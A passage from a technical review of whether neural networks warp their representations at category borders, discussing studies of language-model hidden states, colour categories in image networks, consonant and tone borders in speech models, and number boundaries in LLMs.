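| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Context accounts for 79–91% of the variance in 13 of the 14 models. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on a single line. This share shows no consistent trend with model size and changed little when the analysis covered about 25,000 different tokens instead of about 500.

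Categories can account for a small share of the variance and still be easy to read from the hidden states. If the layer in the example had a separate unit that was always at 8 before a noun and at 12 before a verb, a linear classifier could sort every case correctly, even though the unit's variance would be only 4.

K-means finds compact groups in any cloud of points, so the apparent clusters also need a baseline. Abrahao applied it to random clouds with the same overall shape as the real data, and the real clusters were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as distinct as the random ones. This comparison is strict because any clusters that exist already contribute to the overall shape. Grouping tokens by part of speech instead of with k-means also gave context the largest share.

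Other evidence suggests that the variation due to context is partly systematic. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put each of about 1,000 words into prompts that mention, for example, its sensory properties or a typical situation involving it. They measured how each prompt shifted the word's hidden state from its position in a neutral prompt. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in these shifts. But words with many close neighbours in meaning shifted less, and the shifts in one model helped predict those in another.

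### Does prediction require the spread?

Abrahao argues that a language model needs the remaining variation within a class, which earlier work treated as unfinished collapse. For example, a category might contain only "is" and "are". The subject of the sentence usually determines which word is correct, but if every context where one of them comes next had the same hidden state, the output layer would have to give "is" the same probability every time.

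Abrahao turns this into a lower limit on the spread. Let *q* be the probability of "is", given that one of the two tokens comes next, and let *q̄* be its average over contexts. Let *I* be the information that the context provides about the choice, and let *R* be an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' output weights. The average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, *D*, then satisfies

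$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

The proof relies on the logistic function having a slope of at most ¼, so *q* can't change much unless the hidden state does. If *q* is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the rest, *I* is 0.368. With *R* = 1, the limit is 1.47. Producing these probabilities requires a *D* of at least 4.8, so the limit is correct but loose. If the context gave no information about the choice, *I* would be 0 and nothing would prevent complete collapse. The proof covers categories of two tokens, and the extension to larger ones is a conjecture.

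This convincingly explains why complete collapse can't happen when context matters to the choice, but not why the context share is as large as 79–91%. In the paper's tests, the spread of the token means correlated with *I* across categories in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping tokens. The correlation remained after controlling for the size of the category and for how unpredictable its tokens are without context. Neither the variance due to context alone nor the total variance within categories showed such a relation. The evidence therefore supports the explanation for the variance due to token identity, which is 4–13% of the variance. Abrahao suggests that the rest stores context needed for other parts of the prediction, but the tests don't establish this.

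The correlation could be circular, because the analysis calculates *I* from the same model's outputs. Abrahao therefore used the information values from one model to predict the spread of token means in another. The predictions worked for all twelve ordered pairs of models, with a median correlation of 0.76. The lower limit itself held for all 286 pairs of tokens checked, but this is less informative, because the inequality is proved and the quantity it bounds was typically 21 times as large as required.

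Clustering also changes differently during training than it does in neural collapse. In the Pythia models, the category share peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to about 6% while prediction kept improving. It later partly recovered in four of the six sizes studied. The share also peaked early, fell and partly recovered in OLMo-2, a model from another family. These results come from fairly small, older models on English text, and nobody has repeated the measurement on much larger ones.

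### Categories as polytopes

A language model's output layer has one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, regardless of context. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) uses these vectors to study how a model represents categories of meaning. Earlier work had described contrasts, such as male and female, as directions. Park and colleagues extend this to features without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and represent each by a vector with a definite length as well as a direction.

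A category with several members is then a polytope, a figure with flat sides whose corners are the vectors of its members. Three members give a triangle and four usually give a tetrahedron. The vector for a broad concept is perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector for a narrower one. If the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0), those for "bird", "fish" and "mammal" might be (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, −1, −1). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". Moving from "bird" to "fish" leaves the first coordinate at 2, which the authors expect because changing the kind of animal should not affect whether something is an animal.

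In the final version of their paper, Park and colleagues tested the idea on the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that links words by relations such as "a bird is an animal". The difference between a concept's vector and its parent's was close to perpendicular to the parent's vector, but not when the parents were chosen at random.

This result is less specific than it seems. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. A fuller version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, makes the same objection to the polytopes. Polytopes are common because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle.

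The right angles can also come from averaging. Suppose four unrelated words have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The "parent" is the average of all four, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the "child" is the average of the first two, (½, ½, 0, 0). Their difference, (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), is perpendicular to the parent, although the categories mean nothing. If the parent were the average of four other such words, the cosine between it and the difference would be −0.58, so a comparison with random parents would seem to confirm the theory. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but their parents and children also share words.

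### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) propose that the hierarchy has a simpler source, which is how often words occur together. Words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. For example, after correcting for how common the words are, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". In their data, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between two words.

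They show mathematically what this implies for word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. The directions in which the vectors vary most should first separate the broad branches of the hierarchy, then the finer ones. In a small tree of organisms, plants should separate from animals before birds separate from fish. At the rate of decline they fitted for organisms, the plant–animal split would account for about 1.5 times as much variation as the bird–fish split.

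Both word2vec vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B matched this pattern much better than vectors with shuffled labels, across many small trees from WordNet. An artificial set of vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve also reproduced the right angles between parents and children. Those angles arise easily, so the order of the splits is stronger evidence.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their result shows that co-occurrence can produce such a geometry, but not that it does so in Gemma, because their theory doesn't cover how transformers learn. They also excluded words that were ambiguous within their vocabulary.

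### Which findings show warping?

None of these studies shows stretching at a category boundary, but neural collapse comes closest because it shows compression within categories. A class's training images move closer together as training proceeds, relative to the distances between classes, which counts as warping on the broad definition. The other findings concern clusters or directions.

| Finding | What it shows | What a test of boundary warping would add |
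|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | Tight clusters of training examples | Ambiguous inputs between the classes |
| Variance shares in language models | Category accounts for little of the spread | Pairs of inputs that differ by equal amounts |
| Polytopes and right angles | Positions and directions of concept vectors | A series of steps from one concept to another |
| Splits from co-occurrence | Directions that separate branches of a hierarchy | The same |

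A description of categories can include borders without providing evidence of warping. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents a concept such as "bird" by attributes such as having feathers and laying eggs. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and the concept is the region beyond all the thresholds. But the thresholds and the sharpness of the border are part of the analysis, and a threshold can sort evenly spaced words as well as clustered ones.

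Word meanings are hard to use in a better test because there is no agreed series of equal steps from "bird" to "fish". Numbers are more suitable, since the differences between them are known in advance.

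## Do category borders form without category labels, and do they stay in place?

Colours and speech sounds can change in small physical steps, and an experimenter can train a network on photographs or recordings without labelling the colours or consonants in them. If borders between colours or consonants still form, labels for those categories can't be the cause. The colour experiments mostly use networks that learned from labels for something else, such as objects. Many of the speech models learned from recordings without any labels.

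### Seven borders around the hue circle

De Vries and colleagues took ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes. They replaced its output layer, froze all the other weights and trained the new layer to classify colours. The frozen layers' representation of colour therefore came from training on object recognition.

Each training image showed the word "color" in a fully bright and saturated hue on a grey background. In the six-colour version of the task, the hues came from six bands of the hue circle, each 12° wide, with their centres 60° apart. After training, the experimenters tested the network on hues from the whole circle and recorded where its answer switched from one band to the next.

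A switch alone is little evidence of a category border in the layer, because a network that has learned two bands must switch somewhere between them. If the layer represents hue evenly, the switch should be halfway. With bands centred on 0° and 60°, it would be at 30°, and moving both bands by 20° would move it to 50°. If the layer has its own border at 30°, the switch should stay there.

De Vries and colleagues trained 900 output layers, one for each of 150 band positions at each number of classes from four to nine. The switches clustered at seven or eight places on the circle, and a peak-finding algorithm identified seven. Some peaks were much sharper than others.

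To measure how stable the borders were, the team calculated, for each pair of output layers trained on seven bands in different positions, how far one layer's answers had to shift around the circle to best match the other's. The shifts should be close to zero if the borders are fixed and should vary if the borders follow the bands. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on the seven colour categories, and by 48% with that of a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands. It differed significantly from both, so the borders were mostly but not completely stable.

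The input steps were fairly even. Along this hue scale, only one of the red, green and blue channels changes at a time, and each of the 100 steps changes it by 6% of its range. But the scale has six corners, where one channel stops changing and another starts, and these could produce structural warping. Brightness also varies, since yellow is brighter than blue. De Vries and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random variation in brightness, and the borders moved only slightly. On a circular hue scale without corners, the borders were noisier, but they returned to their earlier positions when the images also varied in brightness. The shape of the scale is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the borders.

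### Searching for the borders in another way

The team checked the positions with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by keeping and recombining the best ones. Each candidate was a set of seven borders. For every category between two borders, the network had to learn to give the same label to two narrow bands of hues, one just inside each border. A candidate's score was the accuracy of a new output layer after three passes through the training images.

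This task is a demanding test of the candidate borders. If the seven categories were equally wide, the two bands of one category would be about 36° apart, while the nearest band of the next category would be only 5° away. The output layer has to group the distant hues together and separate the close ones, which should be easiest if the frozen layers already shrink differences within categories or enlarge them at the borders.

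The search began with 100 random sets. In each generation, the ten best sets survived and 90 recombinations replaced the rest. After 40 generations, the best sets were very similar. The team ran the search twelve times, and the borders agreed well with the earlier ones except between green and turquoise. The first experiment also had no sharp peak there, and people disagree most about this border.

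The search used only the number of borders from the first experiment, so the agreement on their positions is good evidence that the borders exist in the frozen layers. It is weaker evidence of warping in the strict sense, because learning speed depends on how easily an output layer can learn a useful combination of units, and the team didn't measure the distances between neighbouring hues.

The borders also mattered in more complicated images. When the network had to sort images by the colour of three words, ignoring two words in other colours and a coloured background, it made the most errors on training hues near the borders. In another experiment, each of 14 kinds of drawn object had its own band of hues, with two bands in each colour category. The new output layers still recognised an object when its hue changed within the category, but in most cases accuracy fell steeply beyond the border.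 The output layers must have used shape to distinguish the two objects in each category.

### Ten people with an iPad

To compare the network with people, de Vries and colleagues gave a similar matching task to ten observers, two of whom had co-written the paper. Observers saw a coloured ring and tapped whichever of seven coloured disks looked most similar. The disks' hues rotated around the hue circle in 35 steps, and at each step the ring took 35 different hues, so each person completed 1,225 trials.

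People's choices also switched at similar hues regardless of which disks were on offer. In both people and the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow, and green was the broadest. Different people's borders agreed with one another far more than chance would predict. The comparison between people and the network relies on the similarity of the two patterns, not on a statistical test.

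The disks stayed on the screen throughout each trial, so this task avoids the memory problem that McMurray and others found in speech experiments. But observers could have named the ring's colour to themselves and looked for a disk with the same name. The network had no colour names to use, so similar borders in the two systems may have different causes.

### Could object labels have supplied the colours?

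A network could learn colour borders indirectly from ImageNet's object labels. The classes include lemons, oranges and fire engines, and separating yellow from orange helps a network tell lemons from oranges.

De Vries and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of network to sort ImageNet images into just two classes, natural and man-made scenes. Some stable borders appeared again, but they didn't divide the hue circle into human-like categories. This suggests that the object task matters. However, the control changes both what the labels describe and how many there are, from a thousand to two. Sorting scenes may require so little information about hue that most of it disappears before the last layer, and coarse labels may by themselves make a network less like people.

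Other controls suggest that part of the structure comes from the photographs, even without labels. The team ran k-means, the clustering algorithm from the last section, on the hues of vivid pixels from about 535,000 ImageNet images, and many of the borders between its clusters fell near the network's. This is only modest evidence, because the team set the number of clusters to seven. With seven evenly spaced borders on a circle, every hue is within 26° of a border, so a rough match could easily happen by chance.

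The team also attached new output layers to earlier stages of the network. Similar colour categories were already present after the first stage, although the border between cyan and blue was stronger in later stages. Labels also influence early layers during training, so this result doesn't rule out labels as the source of the categories. But the first stage responds only to small patches of an image, so it would be surprising if its colour categories came mainly from object labels.

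A network with random weights gave noisy results with a slight tendency towards fixed borders. When the team trained a network on photographs with randomly shifted hues, its last layer no longer represented colours in hue order. The human-like pattern therefore depends on photographs with meaningful colours, and probably on a task that uses them.

A cleaner test would be to train the same network on the same photographs without labels, then look for the seven borders. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found magnification with one self-supervised method, which makes it plausible that the borders would appear, but they studied borders between kinds of object.

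### Colour categories in vision transformers

Newer work includes models trained without labels, though it measures colour categories differently. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven vision transformers using 330 colour chips from the World Color Survey, which collected colour names across languages. They used COLIBRI, a model of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people, as the reference. It gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red.

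They used several measures. They grouped the chips by k-means and compared the groups with COLIBRI's categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. They also used representational similarity analysis to compare each model's distances with differences in graded membership. Physically similar colours tend to have similar names, so they then removed what ordinary colour distance could explain. If *m* is the model, *f* is graded membership and *l* is colour distance, the remaining correlation is

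$$\rho_{mf\cdot l} = \frac{\rho_{mf}-\rho_{ml}\rho_{fl}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ml}^2)(1-\rho_{fl}^2)}}.$$

For example, if all three correlations were 0.6, the correlation remaining after the correction would be 0.375. These are the results for the best-scoring model of each training type, with the chips shown as shaded spheres:

| Model | What it learned from | Match of groups to categories | Graded match | Graded match beyond colour distance |
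|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Rebuilding hidden parts of images | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2-base | Images without labels | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-B | Images with captions | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B | Images with object labels | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The groups matched human categories about equally well in all eleven models, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, so labels are not necessary for this degree of grouping. But the grouping is moderate, and part of it would arise in any representation that keeps similar colours together. Comparing it with the score for the chips' physical colour coordinates would make it easier to judge.

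The graded match was clearly best in the two MAE models, which learn by rebuilding missing pixels. Igali and Shamoi suggest that this task preserves colour because reconstruction requires it. They treat the result as an association, since the models also differ in training data and size. The graded match was present early in all the models, but only the MAE models kept it to the output.

Neither measure tests for borders. A model could closely match graded human membership by representing gradual transitions well, which is nearly the opposite of having an abrupt border. The MAE models' categories weren't especially compact, so their close match to graded human membership is not evidence of warping.

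A task that requires discrimination would be more informative. Akbarinia (2025, *Neural Networks*) tested categorical colour perception with an odd-one-out task on chips from the World Color Survey. In such a task, the network has to pick out the colour that differs from the others, so its answer depends directly on how it represents their differences. Igali and Shamoi note that the study describes human perception with a small set of basic colour labels, so it can't represent partial membership near a border.

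### Why other studies find large differences from people

In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, however, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) found that colour similarity in both convolutional networks and vision transformers differed strikingly from people's judgements. They tested blocks and stripes of colour, averaged results of image searches, and photographs. A simple algorithm predicted people's judgements better than any of the networks did. It describes each image with 48 numbers, obtained using wavelet filters that respond to patterns of different sizes.

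One of these networks was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and Nadler and colleagues used its second-to-last layer, the same layer that de Vries and colleagues had connected to new output layers. The choice of network and layer therefore explains little of this disagreement, and the measure probably explains more.

A trained output layer can divide green from blue using a single unit, as in the last section's example of nouns and verbs. But similarity across the whole layer depends on all the ways its activations vary. If they varied mainly with brightness, a dark green would be much closer to a dark blue than to a bright green, which would not match what people say about colours.

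Another difference is that De Vries and colleagues varied hue around a circle of vivid colours, whereas Nadler and colleagues chose colours at random, so brightness and saturation varied too. A network with human-like borders around the circle may not have human-like similarities among greyish, dark and pale colours.

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from six models that do learn colour words. When asked to name the World Color Survey chips, the models agreed with people on 83% to 100% of the 111 chips that people name most consistently. On all 330 chips, they agreed with two computational models of human naming on only 64% to 83%. A model that matches people on typical colours could therefore still differ from them on many others, including those near borders.

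How an image presents colours can also change the ranking of models. In Igali and Shamoi's study, CLIP-B had the fourth-best graded match of the eleven models when the chips were shaded spheres, but the ninth-best when they were flat squares. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested CLIP on colour names printed in a different colour on a white background. CLIP's answer matched the written colour 81% of the time and the ink colour 17%. Coloured words may therefore give misleading results for models that have learned to read, although they suit an object classifier.

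Changing the human reference can also change which model looks most human. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human similarity judgements, and according to Igali and Shamoi, CLIP came closest to the fine structure of those judgements. With COLIBRI as the reference, the MAE models did best. "Human-like colour" covers several properties, and only de Vries and colleagues measured whether borders stay in place.

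### Rhyming words and the discriminability index

Self-supervised speech models such as HuBERT, Wav2Vec2 and WavLM provide a stricter test of whether borders form without labels. They learn from recordings alone, often by predicting hidden parts of the signal. *Sylber* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that starts from a relative of HuBERT and learns to represent speech in roughly syllable-length segments. Training moves the activations at each moment of a segment towards that segment's average. The model receives no transcripts or consonant labels.

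To test for categorical perception, Cho and colleagues made continua between 52 pairs of rhyming words that differ in one consonant, such as "down" and "town" or "ball" and "mall". For each pair, they estimated the lip, jaw and tongue movements of both words, interpolated between them in even steps, and turned each of the 51 results into sound. They adjusted the ends of the continua by hand so that they heard one word change to the other near the middle.

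They then calculated the cosine similarity between each sound's representation and those of the two end words. If α is the position on the continuum, from 0 at the left word to 1 at the right word, *s*<sub>L</sub>(α) and *s*<sub>R</sub>(α) are the similarities to the two words. Rhyming words are similar anyway, so the calculation first subtracts the lowest value of each curve, *m*<sub>L</sub> or *m*<sub>R</sub>. The similarities then become a probability that the sound is the right-hand word:

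$$p_R(\alpha) = \frac{s_R(\alpha)-m_R}{\big(s_L(\alpha)-m_L\big)+\big(s_R(\alpha)-m_R\big)}.$$

The probability of the left-hand word is *p*<sub>L</sub> = 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>. For a border at *q*, every sound to the left of *q* should be the left-hand word, so any probability given to the right-hand word there counts as error, and vice versa. The discriminability index is the average error at the best possible border:

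$$DI = \min_q \left[\int_0^q p_R(\alpha)\,d\alpha + \int_q^1 p_L(\alpha)\,d\alpha\right].$$

Cho and colleagues average the index over all the word pairs. A lower index means a more categorical representation, despite its name. The index is 0 if the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the border, and 0.25 if the probability rises in a straight line from one end to the other.

The values in between can be interpreted as the width of the rise in probability. If the probability is flat at both ends and rises in a straight line over a middle stretch of width *w*, the index is *w*/4. A rise over the middle fifth of the continuum would give 0.05. The last column below converts the published scores to widths using this formula, although the real curves may not have this shape.

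| Representation | Discriminability index | Equivalent width of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram (the sound itself) | 0.196 | 78% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.174 | 70% |
| HuBERT | 0.141 | 56% |
| WavLM, large version | 0.140 | 56% |
| SDHuBERT (Sylber's starting point) | 0.131 | 52% |
| Sylber | 0.112 | 45% |

The mel spectrogram, which measures the sound's energy in each frequency band, is the control for uneven steps. Points spaced evenly along an arc would have an index of 0.28 to 0.30, because cosine similarity falls slowly at first. The spectrogram's index is lower, at 0.196, so the sounds themselves already change fastest near the middle, because even steps of the tongue and lips don't produce even steps in sound. The models add the further drop from 0.196, which is large for Sylber, but Sylber's transition still spreads over nearly half the continuum.

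Sylber and HuBERT were not scored in quite the same way. HuBERT produces a series of representations for each word, which Cho and colleagues aligned in time before comparing them, but they averaged Sylber's into one. SDHuBERT's were averaged in the same way as Sylber's and scored 0.131, so Sylber's own training accounts for a smaller improvement than the comparison with HuBERT suggests. The choice of layer, however, favoured HuBERT, Wav2Vec2 and WavLM, because the researchers used the best-scoring layer of each. The comparison includes no untrained speech model, so it can't show how much the design contributes.

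Sylber also loses some information that is irrelevant to the syllable, such as who is speaking. A classifier given one Sylber representation per segment identified the speaker 51% of the time, compared with 81% for one given HuBERT's full series. Sylber's representations are therefore partly invariant to the speaker, although pooling over time may cause some of the loss.

### When the sound before it moves the border

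The discriminability index measures how sharp a border is, not whether it stays in place. In people, the border between two consonants can shift depending on the surrounding sounds. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". Massaro and Cohen found that listeners therefore tend to hear an ambiguous sound between l and r as r after t and as l after s.

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, repeated this experiment with Wav2Vec2. They made eleven-step continua from "lih" to "rih", alone or after t, s or v. For each step, they compared the cosine distances from the sound *X* to the two ends:

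$$\mathrm{sim}(X,R) = 1-\frac{d_C(X,R)}{d_C(X,R)+d_C(X,L)}.$$

A value above 0.5 means that *X* is closer to the r end. In a version fine-tuned on transcribed speech, the switch to r came at step 4 after t and at step 6 after s, so the preceding consonant moved the switch. A switch near the middle is not informative by itself, because an evenly spaced layer would also switch there.

Wav2Vec2 trained without transcripts showed the same bias in a weaker form. In both versions, the bias appeared around the fourth or fifth of the model's twelve transformer layers, which combine information from different moments in the recording. It was absent from a network with random weights and from one trained on non-speech sounds, so it must have come from training on English speech. But de Heer Kloots and Zuidema tested only two synthetic voices and one consonant contrast, and they describe the experiments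 as exploratory.

### Mandarin tones

A larger experiment found no comparable effect without transcripts. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) tested Wav2Vec2 on Mandarin, where a syllable's pitch contour distinguishes words. Tone 3 is usually low and falling, and tone 4 falls from a high pitch. After a syllable that ends high, speakers start tone 3 higher than usual, which makes it sound more like tone 4. Listeners compensate by accepting a higher start as tone 3 in that context.

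The team used recordings of 40 speakers to make about 13,700 14-step continua between tones 3 and 4. Each target syllable was either alone or after a syllable with tone 1, 2 or 4. People hear tone 3 more often after tones 1 and 2, which end high, and tone 4 more often after tone 4, which ends low. Their responses to the syllable alone fall in between.

One version of the model was trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts, slightly more than the 960 hours of English in the earlier study. Its similarities showed no compensation in any layer. A version fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech shifted its border slightly in the later layers, but not as people do. An ambiguous syllable was closer to tone 3 after tone 1, but tone 2 had about the same effect as tone 4.

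Kirby and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to tell the two tones apart. These classifiers did show some compensation, even with the version trained without transcripts. But their training used tone labels, so the result shows that the tones are easy to read from the activations, not that the model formed the categories on its own. On isolated syllables, the classifiers never produced the S-shaped curve typical of people, but this is hard to interpret because their training syllables came from whole sentences.

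The two studies don't directly contradict each other. In the English experiment, a model could benefit from knowing which consonants follow t, and training it to predict hidden stretches of speech encourages it to learn this. In the Mandarin experiment, it would have to discount the effect of one syllable's pitch on the next. Kirby and colleagues point out that pitch also depends on the speaker and the intonation of the sentence, among other things, so the preceding tone is only one of many possible reasons a syllable starts at a high pitch. Self-supervised training may be enough to produce some context effects but not others. Each result comes from very few trained models, so differences between individual models could also contribute to the different findings.

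### Forming a border and keeping it

There is fairly good evidence that borders can form without category labels. The colour evidence comes from a network trained with object labels, which may have helped the borders form. The speech models had no labels at all, and several still separated the ends of a continuum more sharply than the sound itself did. It is less certain how much these networks warp the continuum, because the colour studies didn't measure the distances between neighbouring hues and the speech index combines all the steps into one score. Testing a label-free image model on evenly spaced hues, with pixel distances as a control, would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

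The colour borders mostly stayed in place when the training hues or the number of colour classes changed. Four other ResNets trained on ImageNet, three of them deeper, had nearly the same borders, apart from an occasional extra or missing one. Most of the other convolutional designs that de Vries and colleagues tried had a broadly similar structure, but VGG19 did not. Changing the training task from objects to scenes disrupted the pattern even in the same design.

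Individual borders are less certain than the overall pattern. De Vries and colleagues found that the border between cyan and blue was strongly invariant across network designs, but they list it among the less invariant borders in a test where they moved each training band from one side of its category to the other in the original network. Training bands close to one border also sometimes made the network's answers noisier on the far side of the category instead of moving the border. The researchers acknowledge that colour categories may be weaker in the network than in people.

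In speech, a border sometimes has to move for the category to stay the same, because a listener who ignored the preceding sound would misidentify more of the ambiguous consonants and tones. The English l–r border in Wav2Vec2 moved in the same direction as it does in humans, but the tone border in the model trained without transcripts did not. The colour borders and the l–r border both behaved as they do in humans, although only the colour borders stayed fixed.

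## Do language models show warping at number boundaries?

Unlike colours and speech sounds, written numbers have steps of exactly known size and a known point where a second digit appears. In a 2026 preprint, Cacioli tested whether the hidden states of language models jump at that point and found that they did in all six models. Cacioli concludes that the input format is enough to produce the jump, even in a model without knowledge of the category, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the jump itself.

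Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data and published the code. Still, this is a single-author preprint, and no one else seems to have replicated it.

### What the models receive

A language model doesn't receive characters. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an index number, and the model looks up a learned list of activations for that index. Whether 9 and 10 differ in length therefore depends on the tokeniser. These are the numbers of tokens in the six models:

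| Tokeniser | 9 | 10 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (both versions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit. Mistral and Phi do the same but add a token for the space before the number. Llama has a separate token for each of these numbers, with index 24 for "9" and 605 for "10".

The six models date from 2024 and have 3.8 to 9.2 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Five are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. The sixth is the base version of Llama-3, which was trained only to continue text. Nobody has repeated the experiment on much larger models.

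Besides the numbers from 4 to 20, Cacioli used thirteen numbers from 70 to 130 to look for a jump at 100. The controls were false boundaries at 15 (tested with the numbers 11 to 19) and 150 (tested with numbers from 130 to 170). Cacioli used different sentences for a separate task in which the models had to name the category.

### The jump at 10

The main result is how much better the measured distances fit the additive prediction, which adds a constant for crossing the boundary, than the continuous prediction. The table gives this gain in rank correlation, averaged over the middle layers, and the additional share of variance that the boundary explained in the regression.

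| Model | Gain at 10 | Variance added by the boundary | Gain at 100 | Gain at 150 (false boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.023 | 5% | 0.319 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.032 | 7% | 0.305 | 0.016 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 15% | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 17% | 0.279 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 8% | 0.162 | 0.012 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 27% | 0.476 | 0.012 |

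The additive prediction fitted better in all of these middle layers, in every model and at both real boundaries. Euclidean and cosine distance gave the same result. At the false boundary at 15, the continuous prediction fitted better in all six models.

The gains at 10 are tiny, but large gains were unlikely because the rank correlation between the two predictions is 0.96 for the numbers 4 to 20. A layer whose distances followed the additive order exactly would show a gain of only 0.04. Larger gains can occur when a layer fits neither prediction well, as in Phi, whose distances never correlated above 0.60 with the continuous prediction.

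The distances between neighbours are easier to interpret. Moving from 9 to 10 changed the hidden state 1.42 to 2.29 times as much as the average of the other steps, whereas logarithmic spacing alone would give a ratio of 1.05. At 15, the ratios were between 0.92 and 1.07. This is good evidence of a real jump between 9 and 10, and it doesn't depend on the formula for the additive prediction.

It is harder to say which model has the strongest warping, because Phi had the largest gain at 10 and the largest share of variance from the boundary but the smallest neighbour ratio. Its representation of size is the least orderly of the six models, so a modest jump at the boundary can account for much of the order it has.

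Cacioli also reports that the main direction in which nearby numbers vary turns by 82 to 90 degrees at the boundary. This adds little by itself, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The angles would be remarkable only if the directions away from the boundary were much better aligned.

### Is the jump larger at 100?

Cacioli reports that the effect at 100 is 3.9 to 12.7 times as large as at 10. The proposed reason is that going from two digits to three is a larger break in format, which changes the number of tokens in every tokeniser. But Llama uses one token for 99 and one for 100, and the two Llama models have the largest ratios. The ratios also don't follow from the published gains:

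| Model | Reported ratio | Gain at 100 divided by gain at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.6 | 5.5 |

Rounding is too small to explain the differences, but they don't change the overall pattern. A bigger problem is that a gain at 10 and a gain at 100 are not on the same scale.

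The fixed boost of 1 doesn't explain the difference in rank correlation between the two ranges, even though it is larger relative to the logarithmic distances between 70 and 130, which reach only 0.62, than to those between 4 and 20, which reach 1.61. In both ranges, a boost of 1 already ranks every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that doesn't, and a larger boost wouldn't change the order.

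The choice of numbers matters more. If two predictions have a rank correlation *r* with each other, the difference between their fits to any set of distances has an upper limit:

$$\rho_{\text{additive}} - \rho_{\text{continuous}} \le \sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

If the thirteen numbers were every fifth number from 70 to 130, *r* would again be 0.96 and the limit would be 0.30. Three of the published gains exceed this. So either the numbers are unevenly spaced, probably with several close to 100, or the gains contain an error.

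Uneven spacing would have a large effect on the gain. Suppose the numbers were 70, 80, 90, 95, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 105, 110, 120 and 130. Many pairs on opposite sides of the boundary would be very close together, and *r* would fall to about 0.7. A layer that followed the additive order exactly would then have a gain of about 0.3 instead of 0.04, even though it fit the additive prediction equally well in both cases.

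The narrower range also inflates the effect within the model. If a layer added the same jump of 0.3 at both boundaries, the jump would make up 16% of the distance from 4 to 20 but 33% of the distance from 70 to 130. The continuous prediction did fit much worse in the narrower range, where its best correlation in each model was between 0.14 and 0.44, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 for the numbers 4 to 20.

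The jump at 100 replicates the one at 10, but nobody has shown that it is larger. A fair comparison could use the numbers 7 to 13 and the same numbers multiplied by ten. Corresponding pairs in the two sets have the same ratio, so their logarithmic distances would match, and a regression could estimate the size of each jump.

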